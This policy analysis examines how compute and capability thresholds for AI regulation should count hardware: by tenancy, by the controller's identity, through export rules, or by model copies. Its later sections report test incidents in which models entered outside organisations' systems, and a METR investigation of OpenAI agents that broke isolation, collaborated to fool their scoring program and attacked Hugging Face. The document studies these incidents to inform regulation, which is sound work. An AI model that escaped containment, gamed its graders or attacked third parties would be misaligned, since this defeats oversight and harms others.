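For training, hardware controlled by one party is a greater worry than the same hardware divided among many. Alpha can use all of Site B to train one model and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days. At Site A, the other 39 tenants have 90,000 H100-equivalents, an average of about 2,300 each. At 40% utilisation, a tenant with 2,300 would need about three and a half years for the same run. If the government exempted dedicated hardware, it would stop counting the 80,000 H100-equivalents that could produce a frontier model within weeks, but still count the 90,000 that could do so only if dozens of customers cooperated.

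Providers are also a weaker check on developers at dedicated sites. They often see less of what runs on machines reserved for one customer, and when a developer is its own provider, a regulator has no second company's records to compare with the developer's.

Even an independent provider may hesitate to act against a tenant that fills a whole data center. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from these rentals. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic's payments would rise from $1.25 billion a month, in the terms SpaceX filed in June, to about $3.1 billion a month once Anthropic had all the capacity. SpaceX would risk a large part of its income by reporting Anthropic to the authorities, whereas a provider with 40 tenants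 could report one and lose that tenant's business without much damage.

### What happens if Site B is exempt

If Alpha and Beta count together and nothing is exempt, they have 170,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose the government then exempts any site that a provider leases entirely to one tenant. Site B drops out, and the total becomes:

30,000 + 60,000 = 90,000

Alpha's total is below the limit of 100,000, but it still rents the same chips and could start the same training run tomorrow. It could also lease another site of any size without adding to its total.

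The exemption might be hard to confine to leased sites. Beta owns Site C and is its only user, so that site is single-tenant too, and Beta could reasonably object to being treated more strictly just because it bought its hardware. If dedicated servers in shared sites also qualified, Alpha could ask the provider to move its 30,000 H100-equivalents at Site A onto dedicated servers.

| What the government exempts | Site A | Site B | Site C | Total |
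|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| Sites leased to one tenant | 30,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Also data centres that one company owns and uses | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Also dedicated servers in shared sites | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the broadest exemption, the two companies could control 170,000 H100-equivalents and have none of them count toward the limit. Any developer close to the limit would switch to dedicated hardware if it could afford to. The limit would then apply mainly to customers too small to rent whole machines, who are the least likely to train a frontier model.

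A real project with several dedicated sites could escape in the same way. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Claude runs on Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres across three states. New Carlisle is part of this project. If each site qualified separately for an exemption, Anthropic's total could exclude them all.

A government might instead set a stricter limit for dedicated hardware, on the grounds that it is better suited to large training runs. Alpha could also avoid that limit easily, by lending 100 chips at Site B to a university and describing the site as shared. Any rule that depends on tenancy would therefore need to set a minimum share for the other tenants and specify whether affiliates such as Alpha and Beta count as one tenant or two.

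### Four kinds of relief

A government could exempt dedicated hardware entirely, set a higher limit for it, accept one report where it would otherwise require two, or grant relief only to sites that agree to monitoring or audits. Whether any of these makes sense depends on the purpose of the limit, which may be to restrain the scale of training, protect model weights from theft, or make sure that somebody can shut the hardware down in an emergency.

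**Full exemption** fails on all three counts. It leaves the hardware best suited to large training runs out of the total. It also exempts sites that probably hold some of the most valuable weights, and it could leave the authorities without a record of whom to call in an emergency. Yet single tenancy is most useful to a regulator in an emergency, because cutting the power at Site B would stop only Alpha's work, while cutting it at Site A would also stop the work of 39 other tenants. This is a good reason to plan shutdowns around dedicated sites, which the government can do only if those sites are on its register.

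**A higher limit** at least keeps the sites on the register. One difficulty is that a controller may have both dedicated and shared hardware, so two separate limits would be awkward to apply. It would be simpler to count each dedicated chip as half a chip, which has the same effect as doubling the limit for a company with only dedicated hardware. If both Site B and Site C qualified, the total for Alpha and Beta would be:

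30,000 + (0.5 × 80,000) + (0.5 × 60,000) = 100,000

They would be exactly at the limit and free to continue. The discount would weaken restraints on training, since a chip at Site B is at least as useful for a large run as one at Site A. It would make sense for protecting weights only if isolation roughly halved the risk of theft, which would be very hard to show, and the number of chips is a poor guide to how well a company protects its weights. The discount makes no difference to emergency shutdown at sites that remain over the limit, but sites that fall below it might no longer have to prepare for one. It would also soon be out of date. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's table of large sites, so doubling the limit would accommodate only about seven months of growth.

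**One report instead of two** is much easier to accept, because the 80,000 H100-equivalents at Site B would still count toward Alpha's total. The safest choice is a joint report that both companies sign, since the provider knows the hardware and Alpha knows the workload. The regulator could no longer compare two independent filings, which matters more when the provider depends on the tenant for its income. Letting the regulator demand separate reports whenever it had doubts would be a sensible precaution. This relief changes nothing for a developer that owns and runs its site, because only one company had to report in the first place.

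**Conditional relief** can work for all three purposes, but each needs a different condition. For the scale of training, the regulator could leave out a site that only answers customers' questions, as long as monitoring confirmed that no large training run was happening there. Colossus 1 might qualify if Anthropic used it only in this way. But a site's use can change quickly. SpaceX's AI business once used Colossus 1 for its own models, then handed the whole site to a competitor by contract. In May, Musk said that SpaceX "might need it back", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. The companies have since amended the terms but kept the 90-day notice period. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that either side can first give notice in January 2027 under one agreement and in March under the other, so some of the capacity could change hands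 by early April. An annual audit would be too slow to catch such a change, so the relief would have to end automatically when the tenant or the type of work changed.

A single-tenant site could have fewer security inspections if it passed an independent test of who can get at the model weights, covering the developer's and the provider's staff as well as outsiders. Passing would be no reason to reduce the site's counted capacity. Heim and colleagues point out that American data centres already have to take special precautions if they handle certain health or defence data, so there is precedent for tying security duties to what a building contains.

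For emergency shutdown, a regulator could require drills in which the operator cuts off the site within an hour without the tenant's help. A leased site has an advantage because the operator would not be losing its own training run. The 90 days' notice in a commercial lease is too long for an emergency, so the operator would need a legal right to act at once and protection from lawsuits by the tenant. At a site that a developer owns and runs, the regulator would need an inspector on the premises or a way to cut the power that the developer could not override.

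If Alpha accepted monitoring and used Site B only to serve customers, the government could reasonably leave the site out of its total, and Alpha and Beta would have 90,000 between them. The total would return to 170,000 the day Alpha began a large training run there.

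## Whether the controller's identity should change the limit

So far the hypothetical government's limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents has been the same for everyone. The regulator works out T(p), the total for a party p, and compares it with one number. Many governments let the number depend on the party too, so the test becomes

T(p) ≤ L(p)

where L(p) is the limit for that party. It might be zero for a hostile army, 100,000 for Alpha and unlimited for the government's own defence ministry.

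### Nationality, security, academic status and military use

Export controls most often distinguish between controllers by nationality. The American remote-access rule, for example, restricts companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are.

A second trait is security standing. The United States lets some data-centre companies become "validated end users", which can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Under the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, this status depends on both a company's security practices and its ownership. Server rooms may not have windows. Each site needs either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and an accredited outside assessor must confirm every year that the company meets a long list of federal security controls.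 The company must also show that nobody in China or another embargoed country has influence over it through ownership.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated amendments, exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. A university that trained a commercial model would have lost the exemption for that work. The EU AI Act excludes systems and models developed solely for scientific research, whether or not the developer is a university.

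A university exemption seems to add little to a high threshold. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which very few university departments could spend on one model. The exemption would therefore matter only for a university project on the scale of a leading developer's, and a regulator would presumably want to know about that project. A threshold based on size already protects ordinary research without anyone having to define a university.

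Military use can count for or against a party. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exemption depends on purpose, so it can cover a private contractor's system but not a defence ministry's chatbot for pension enquiries. A system sold to both the army and the public remains subject to the Act. The exemption leaves European governments in charge of their own armies. The US government is concerned about foreign militaries, so its conditions for validated companies count military ties against a company. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries must have no ties, including joint research, to military or military-intelligence end users as the export regulations define them.

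### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most elaborate attempt to vary compute limits by identity is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in its last days in office. According to Harithas (2025), the earlier policy targeted China and a handful of other countries, while the new one regulated who could import advanced chips, how many they could have and where they could put them.

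The bureau required a licence to export advanced chips to any country in the world and then made exceptions. Buyers in 18 close allies, such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, could generally avoid the licence by certifying that they would follow certain rules. For China and other countries under an American arms embargo, the bureau would presume that it should refuse. Everybody else fell into a middle group that included Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, and this group had numerical limits. The bureau set them in units of total processing performance, so dividing by an H100's score of 15,840 gives the number of chips:

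| Route for the middle group | Limit (total processing performance) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per owner per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to one country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |
| The same, if its government signed an arrangement | up to 1,580,000,000 | about 99,700 |
| One validated national company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
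| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 319,700 |

The country cap combined purchases by buyers who might have had no connection beyond being in the same country. Once licensed sales reached the cap, the bureau would refuse further applications, so a hospital group that wanted 3,000 chips could have lost out to a games company that applied earlier. The three strangers with servers in one building face the same problem on a smaller scale.

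Small orders did not count toward the cap, which made it less strict. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of orders were this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. Universities qualified because their orders were small, and an ordinary business could have used the same exception. The exception still allowed a buyer 1,700 H100s a year. At 40% utilisation, that many chips perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, twice the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If subsidiaries counted as separate owners, a group with ten of them could have bought 17,000 a year.

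A government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States, while a company could become exempt from the country cap by gaining national validated status. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that a company buying under an ordinary licence used up part of the host country's allocation, but that once it had this status, its chips counted only toward its own allocation. The bureau set the company allocations to keep such firms about 12 months behind the cluster size that the most advanced models would need. National validation also required an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, so a company could not obtain it alone.

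Companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 allies could instead apply for "universal" status, which set limits as percentages rather than fixed numbers. A universal company could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group and at most 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

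To apply a percentage limit, the bureau had to decide which chips counted towards a company's total, as any controller rule must. It attributed chips by title, counting those owned by the company and all its parents and subsidiaries. The test would have favoured large owners. A company with 5 million H100s could have placed 7% of them, or 350,000, in one country, which is seven times the ordinary cap for a whole country. The cloud provider in the hypothetical example, with 200,000, could have placed only 14,000.

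The allied exemption depended on both where a data centre was and where its owner's ultimate parent was headquartered. A data centre in Germany did not qualify if the ultimate parent was in Switzerland. A test based only on location would have been too easy to exploit, because the bureau had seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Location still mattered because someone could steal chips or model weights from a trusted company's site in a risky place.

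The combination could give odd results, because the limit on the same chips would depend on which authorisation Beta sought. Suppose that Site C, with its 60,000 H100-equivalents, is in a middle-group country. Under ordinary licences, Beta would exceed the whole country's cap. As a validated national company, it would have been slightly over its allocation in the second quarter of 2025 (about 59,900) and well within it in the third (about 79,900). Now suppose that Alpha is American and that Beta applies for universal status as a member of Alpha's group. The group owns only Beta's 60,000 chips, because Alpha rents the rest, so the 7% limit would be 4,200 chips.

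### The rule's unfinished repeal

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

The repeal has been slow to follow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the announcement at a senator's request. It found that the Commerce Department had only started the repeal, and that the rule stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finishes. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also treated the department's instruction to its officials not to enforce the rule as a rule in itself, which brings the instruction under the Congressional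 Review Act, the law that lets Congress overturn agencies' regulations. A copy of the federal code that CustomsMobile had last checked for updates on 26 August 2026 still included the rule's geographic limits, part of the most detailed set of identity-based compute limits that any government had written.

### Half of American purchases

The January 2026 rule on exports to China, with its checks on remote users, also has a numerical limit. For each type of chip it covers, total shipments to China may not exceed 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States. CNAS worked out what this means for NVIDIA's H200. Of roughly 2 million H200s sold, it assumed that 85% went to American customers:

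2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Adding a comparable chip from AMD brings the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so China's allowance is about 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have given Switzerland. If the administration also approved the older and lesser-known chips that meet the rule's technical criteria, the total could reach 2.3 million.

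This cap applies to China as a whole, so one Chinese developer could buy most of the allowance, although exporters must certify that military-linked and blacklisted users will not get access. The cap is also not based on how much computing is dangerous. If American customers had bought twice as many H200s, China could buy twice as many too, and a model trained on them would be no safer. The cap makes more sense as an attempt to preserve an American lead, and even then the government can approve exports above it. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) complain that American policy leaves open whether the aim is to cap China's capability, slow it down or just influence the conditions under which it grows.

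The 900,000 figure is not a forecast of deliveries, because deliveries also depend on which suppliers China wants its developers to use. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves imports selectively and sometimes requires the buyer to purchase Chinese chips as well.

### American-run and locally run capacity in the Gulf

The agreements with Gulf states instead allocate chips by the operator's nationality. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes a preliminary deal under which the United Arab Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips a year. About 400,000 would go to data centres run by American companies and 100,000 to systems run by G42, the Emirati AI company, although all of the chips would be in the Emirates.

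"American-run" can mean several things. Under a 2024 partnership, Microsoft runs its cloud service inside data centres that G42 owns. A binding agreement between the companies requires G42 to screen out Chinese customers, sets up a joint committee that is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and sends disputes to arbitration in London. At the Stargate UAE campus, G42 is paying for and building the site, and American companies are expected to run the AI systems, but Chavez found no equivalent agreement there. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company HUMAIN planned to own and run a first batch of 18,000 chips itself. A regulator who treats the first two as safely American should account for the host's control of the building and probably the power supply.

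When Chavez wrote in October 2025, the United States had not yet authorised the chips for Stargate. The following month, the Commerce Department announced that G42 and HUMAIN could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That is about a third of G42's reported annual share. The larger split remains an expectation about future licences, and no published rule establishes it.

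### Why a regulator might treat parties differently

A single limit works poorly when governments fear different things from different parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it had based its controls on China on the danger that military and intelligence services could use even small quantities of chips for weapons design or surveillance. A universal limit low enough to prevent this would also deny ordinary hospitals and cloud providers the chips they need, while one high enough for a cloud provider would let a hostile army have 100,000 chips. When the concern is deliberate harm that needs little hardware, the controller's intent matters more than the number of chips, so the limit should take it into account.

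Security also varies widely between companies with the same number of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security required validated companies to keep the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated devices and to measure how fast information could leave through every connection to those devices. If somebody could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to replace open access with a narrow, reviewed interface. An inspector can test whether a company has done this far more easily than they can judge its motives.

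Accountability is another argument for varying the limit by controller. Validated companies had to report their chips site by site twice a year, keep records for five years and open them to audit. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status, and with it the ability to expand. The bureau wanted the caps on everyone else to encourage companies to qualify, and that incentive would disappear if good and bad operators faced the same rules. The US government can also fine an American company or question its managers in person, which it cannot easily do with a company abroad.

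These are good reasons to refuse chips to some buyers and to demand better security from the rest. They are weaker reasons to let a trusted company have more computing power than anyone else, because the danger from a large training run may have little to do with trust.

### Why a regulator might want one limit

Scher and colleagues mainly fear AI systems that pursue unintended goals and that people can no longer stop. If that is the danger, a well-meaning laboratory can cause it as easily as a hostile one. Careful staff might notice the problem sooner, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to align such a system, and they argue that superintelligence built by any actor would threaten everyone. They also think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

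A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same model, whatever the reputation of the company that trained it. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in the Diffusion Rule that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the user is validated and the country is an ally with strong export controls. A trusted controller may be less likely to have an accident or a theft, but a bigger cluster may produce a model that does more damage if either happens.

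A customer can also benefit from a provider's favoured status, because a validated provider could own the chips and rent them out. The bureau's conditions barred the provider from training models above 10^26 FLOP for customers headquartered outside the allied group, but allowed it to rent them computing power to run models. In the example, the provider might hold the validated status while Alpha chose every workload at Site B. An inspector would then have checked the provider's physical security but learned little about Alpha.

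Other controllers can obtain chips under another company's name. CNAS reports that Huawei, which is on the American blacklist, probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. CNAS also cites a Georgetown study of companies that had won several AI contracts from China's military, nearly three-quarters of which were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. If a regulator had set higher limits for civilian companies, most of these military suppliers would have qualified for them.

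Politics also affects who is on the list of trusted parties. In January 2025 the bureau's default was to refuse exports of advanced chips to China. A year later it was considering exports of the H200 case by case, and the government was taking a 25% charge on each sale, though the Chinese army's intentions had presumably not improved much. If governments can revise a list this quickly, companies will lobby to be on it, and for a large developer lobbying may be cheaper than better security.

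State exemptions raise the largest difficulty. Scher and colleagues warn that whoever first controls a superintelligence could gain unrivalled economic and military power, and that on current trends the decision might rest with one to ten people. They have a private company in mind, perhaps working with government agencies. A limit that binds companies but exempts the defence ministry would direct the largest clusters to an institution that already has an army, and secrecy would keep most citizens from finding out. Governments may never let civilian inspectors into military data centres, which is the usual reason given for thinking that no law is possible without an exemption. But a government could still count its own hardware toward the limit and report the figure in secret to a committee of the legislature.

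### One limit, with membership deciding who may host

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies the same limits on unmonitored chips and training runs to everyone, including laboratories, governments and universities, regardless of their country or safety record.

The controller's identity would still affect who can have a monitored facility. Member countries would accept inspectors and could keep large clusters under inspection. Non-members would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, and eventually sanctions or worse, so in effect only members would hold monitored hardware. This use of identity is easier to defend than a higher limit for friendly countries, because members differ from non-members in whether inspectors can see what their chips are doing, and any country could join.

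However, countries subject to the same limit would not have equal influence over where it was set. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and the paper recommends that few parties have a say in changing it. A country that doubted either founder's good faith would therefore have much less influence over the limit than the founders did. The paper also concedes that some elements of the agreement, such as central AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, could help an authoritarian government, but it considers this a smaller risk than a race to superintelligence.

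### Trusted companies whose tests went wrong

The argument from trust was challenged in 2026, when models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of outside organisations during tests. A regulator listing trusted developers at the start of that year would probably have included all three, because they are large companies in a friendly jurisdiction with money to spend on security. Nobody suggests that they meant to attack anyone, but their standing did not keep their models confined to the tests.

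Defenders of identity-based limits could reply that they never claimed containment would be perfect. They want a trusted company to notice a failure, tell people and fix the cause, and a hostile or careless operator might do none of these.

Anthropic's case supports part of this reply. The company published an account of its own incidents in July 2026, which a less accountable developer might have avoided. But some of the tests dated from April, so disclosure came months after the first failure. For Meta and Google, the reply depends on who noticed the intrusion first. If the company's own monitoring caught it, that is evidence of good controls, but if the victim found it, the case supports outside monitoring instead. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own systems.

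Even a company that did everything right after a failure would not have earned a higher limit. Detection and disclosure help other people respond, so they are good reasons to grant a company a licence, and concealment is a good reason to revoke one. A capacity limit is meant to reduce the damage done before anyone detects a failure, and these incidents suggest that detection can take a long time even at well-run companies.

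Suppose the hypothetical government nevertheless doubled the limit to 200,000 for any company that passed a security test. Alpha and Beta, with 170,000 between them, would be under it. The government would at least have to copy the American condition that parents and subsidiaries pass as well, or Alpha could take the test at a well-guarded Site B and use the extra allowance at Site C. It would also have to test the cloud provider, whose staff can access Alpha's machines. If Alpha linked all 170,000 for one run, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days, compared with 29 days at the ordinary limit, and the regulator would have 12 fewer days to notice a problem. The government could instead reward good security with faster approvals or fewer inspections and leave the limit at 100,000.

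## Capability thresholds: the model, its running copies or the party with access

A regulator who bases a limit on what a model can do, rather than on hardware, still has to decide what the limit applies to. Suppose a test finds that Alpha's model has dangerous abilities. The extra duties could apply to any machine that runs the model's weights, apply to each data centre where Alpha runs the model, or depend on which customers Alpha lets use it.

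### How a test result triggers safeguards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable unless they had reduced it. The promise, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), lets companies define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which the model runs. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies were increasingly using capabilities.

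OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

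For cyberattacks, a model with suitable tools reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the results with scores chosen in advance. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask experts to investigate further. A high score doesn't by itself establish that a model has reached a capability threshold, because the committee weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

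GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for cyberattacks, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on an existing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

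Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its protections and then judged them sufficient. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had been rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI therefore defined the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether its own response was good enough. These choices also matter outside the company because its published account of how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice is based on the framework (OpenAI, 2026).

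### Whether the thresholds count copies or compute

None of OpenAI's thresholds specifies a number of running copies or an amount of computing power. Under the thresholds as written, a model reaches Critical at the same capability level whether it has one running copy or 20,000.

Quantity does matter indirectly. A model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which requires enough copies for every researcher. One test for Critical is whether the model can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of twenty) and sustain that pace for several months. This surely depends on how many copies work on the problem and how many chips they have for experiments, so a company with a large fleet could cross the threshold with a model that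 would stay below it at a small laboratory.

One safeguard also depends on the scale of use. At the High threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI requires protection against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI doesn't give a number for "large-scale" in the threshold table.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from compute thresholds and risk thresholds. As in Koessler's work with Heim, compute thresholds would serve only as a first filter, and capability thresholds would be a main trigger for safeguards. A risk threshold would directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by requiring that a model not raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind, but they think estimates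 of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

A risk estimate would have to include the number of copies, since more copies mean more chances for something to go wrong. But a risk threshold also needs a unit. Koessler and colleagues cite a British nuclear rule under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. An operator with ten plants could comply at every one and still impose about ten times the total risk of an operator with one. A limit on the risk per copy would have the same weakness.

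### One model, several scores

A test measures a model together with the software around it, called a harness. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize foundation, the harness passes each puzzle to the model, carries out its moves and manages what it remembers from earlier steps. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

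Both tests used the same weights. If a capability threshold had been set at 90% on these puzzles, Astra would have been far below or well above it, depending on the harness. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the higher score is more relevant to a safety threshold because anyone with access to the software that produced it can get the same performance.

Scores also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. Epoch AI tests models on a set of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two within a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000 in compute. Whether it met a threshold of "solves at least four" would therefore have depended on the budget.

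OpenAI's framework tries to measure the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model. Testers use the strongest settings, the best available software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even so, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the same model. This is sensible, but the best available software changes from month to month, and the framework does not fix a budget. A law would probably need to specify the software and the budget, and require a new test when either changed substantially.

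### How many copies the hardware can run

The number of copies that a party can run is

N = C ÷ c

where C is the party's capacity and c is the capacity that each copy needs. As an assumption, let each copy of Alpha's model need 8 H100-equivalents:

| Hardware | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha's reservation at Site A | 30,000 | 3,750 |
| Site B | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Site C, if Beta's hardware counts | 60,000 | 7,500 |
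| Total | 170,000 | 21,250 |

Once Alpha finishes a training run at Site B, it can run 10,000 copies of the new model on the same 80,000 H100-equivalents without buying anything.

The figure of 8 H100-equivalents per copy is rough. H100-equivalents measure only speed, but a copy also needs enough memory to hold its weights. Better software can also lower the requirement. If engineers halved it to 4, Alpha's total would double to 42,500 copies without new chips. Safeguards can raise the requirement. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If Alpha's monitoring raised the requirement from 8 to 9.6, its 30,000 H100-equivalents at Site A would run 3,125 copies instead of 3,750.

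An agent is a model working through a task with tools, and one copy of the weights can serve many agents by processing their requests together. At 20 agents per copy, Alpha could run 75,000 agents on its share of Site A. A legal threshold of "1,000 copies" would have to specify whether a copy is a set of weights loaded on chips or an agent at work.

The formula also shows why the size of a party's fleet affects what it can get out of a model. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, $220,000 buys 110,000 chip-hours, or 13,750 hours of one copy. A customer running a single copy would need about 19 months to use that much. Alpha could use it in under four hours with its 3,750 copies at Site A, if the work divided neatly among them.

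### When more copies add danger

Extra copies often just do more of the same harmless work. If Alpha doubles the 3,750 copies that answer its customers' questions, it can answer more questions. Adding copies also does little for a model that lacks an essential piece of knowledge, since every copy lacks it.

Repeated attempts matter when success is rare but easy to recognise. Suppose a single attempt at a difficult attack succeeds one time in 1,000, and the attempts are independent. With 3,750 copies trying once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

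1 − 0.999^3,750 ≈ 98%

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so real attempts would not be fully independent and the true figure would be lower. Extra attempts also help only if it is easy to check which one worked. A program can often detect at once whether it has broken into a computer, whereas someone with 3,750 recipes for a biological weapon would need a laboratory and a lot of time to find out whether any worked. Multiplying copies therefore seems more worrying for cyberattacks than for biology, where even one copy advising one competent person might pose an unacceptable risk.

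Some crimes are dangerous because of their volume. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks covers models that remove the bottlenecks limiting how many attacks people can carry out. One copy of a model that writes ordinary fraudulent emails is a nuisance, but thousands of copies could each study a different victim and keep up a conversation. A test of one copy would miss this difference because each copy's ability is unchanged.

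Copies can also cooperate, which is the hardest case for a threshold applied to one model at a time. The best evidence comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI did not pay them for the assessment.

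While testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they began working together on ways to fool the program that scored them. This work led to an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

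METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own tasks but gave the others information. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with that coordinator. Because the agents divided the labour, the group was more capable than 700 agents working separately.

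OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at High rather than Critical, so a group that included a model below the highest threshold broke into a real company. An unreleased internal model also took part and may have done much of the difficult work, which makes this evidence less conclusive. Nobody can tell from the incident whether 70 agents would have managed the same attack, because it wasn't a controlled experiment. METR also relied on AI tools, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

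Despite these doubts, the incident is a strong reason to test groups of agents as well as single ones. Raman and colleagues had already recommended evaluating how models interact. A capacity limit would be a poor substitute for such tests. If each of the 1,200 agents had needed its own copy at 8 H100-equivalents, together they would have used 9,600, less than a tenth of the hypothetical government's limit. At 20 agents per copy, they would have used only 480.

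### Attaching the threshold to the weights

If a threshold attaches to the weights, the duties apply wherever those weights run. Alpha could not escape them by moving its model from Site B to Site C, or by asking Beta to run it. The duties would also cover stored copies of the weights.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put forward a particularly pure version in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes that developers agree on common limits based on how well a model predicts text after pre-training, together with other measurements. The usual measure is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

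loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a test text, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability at around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would stop at an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a specified milestone.

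The advantage of loss for this purpose is that it depends only on the model's weights, not on the harness, tools, safeguards or number of copies. Pachocki also thinks it tracks general ability well, including abilities that nobody has thought to test.

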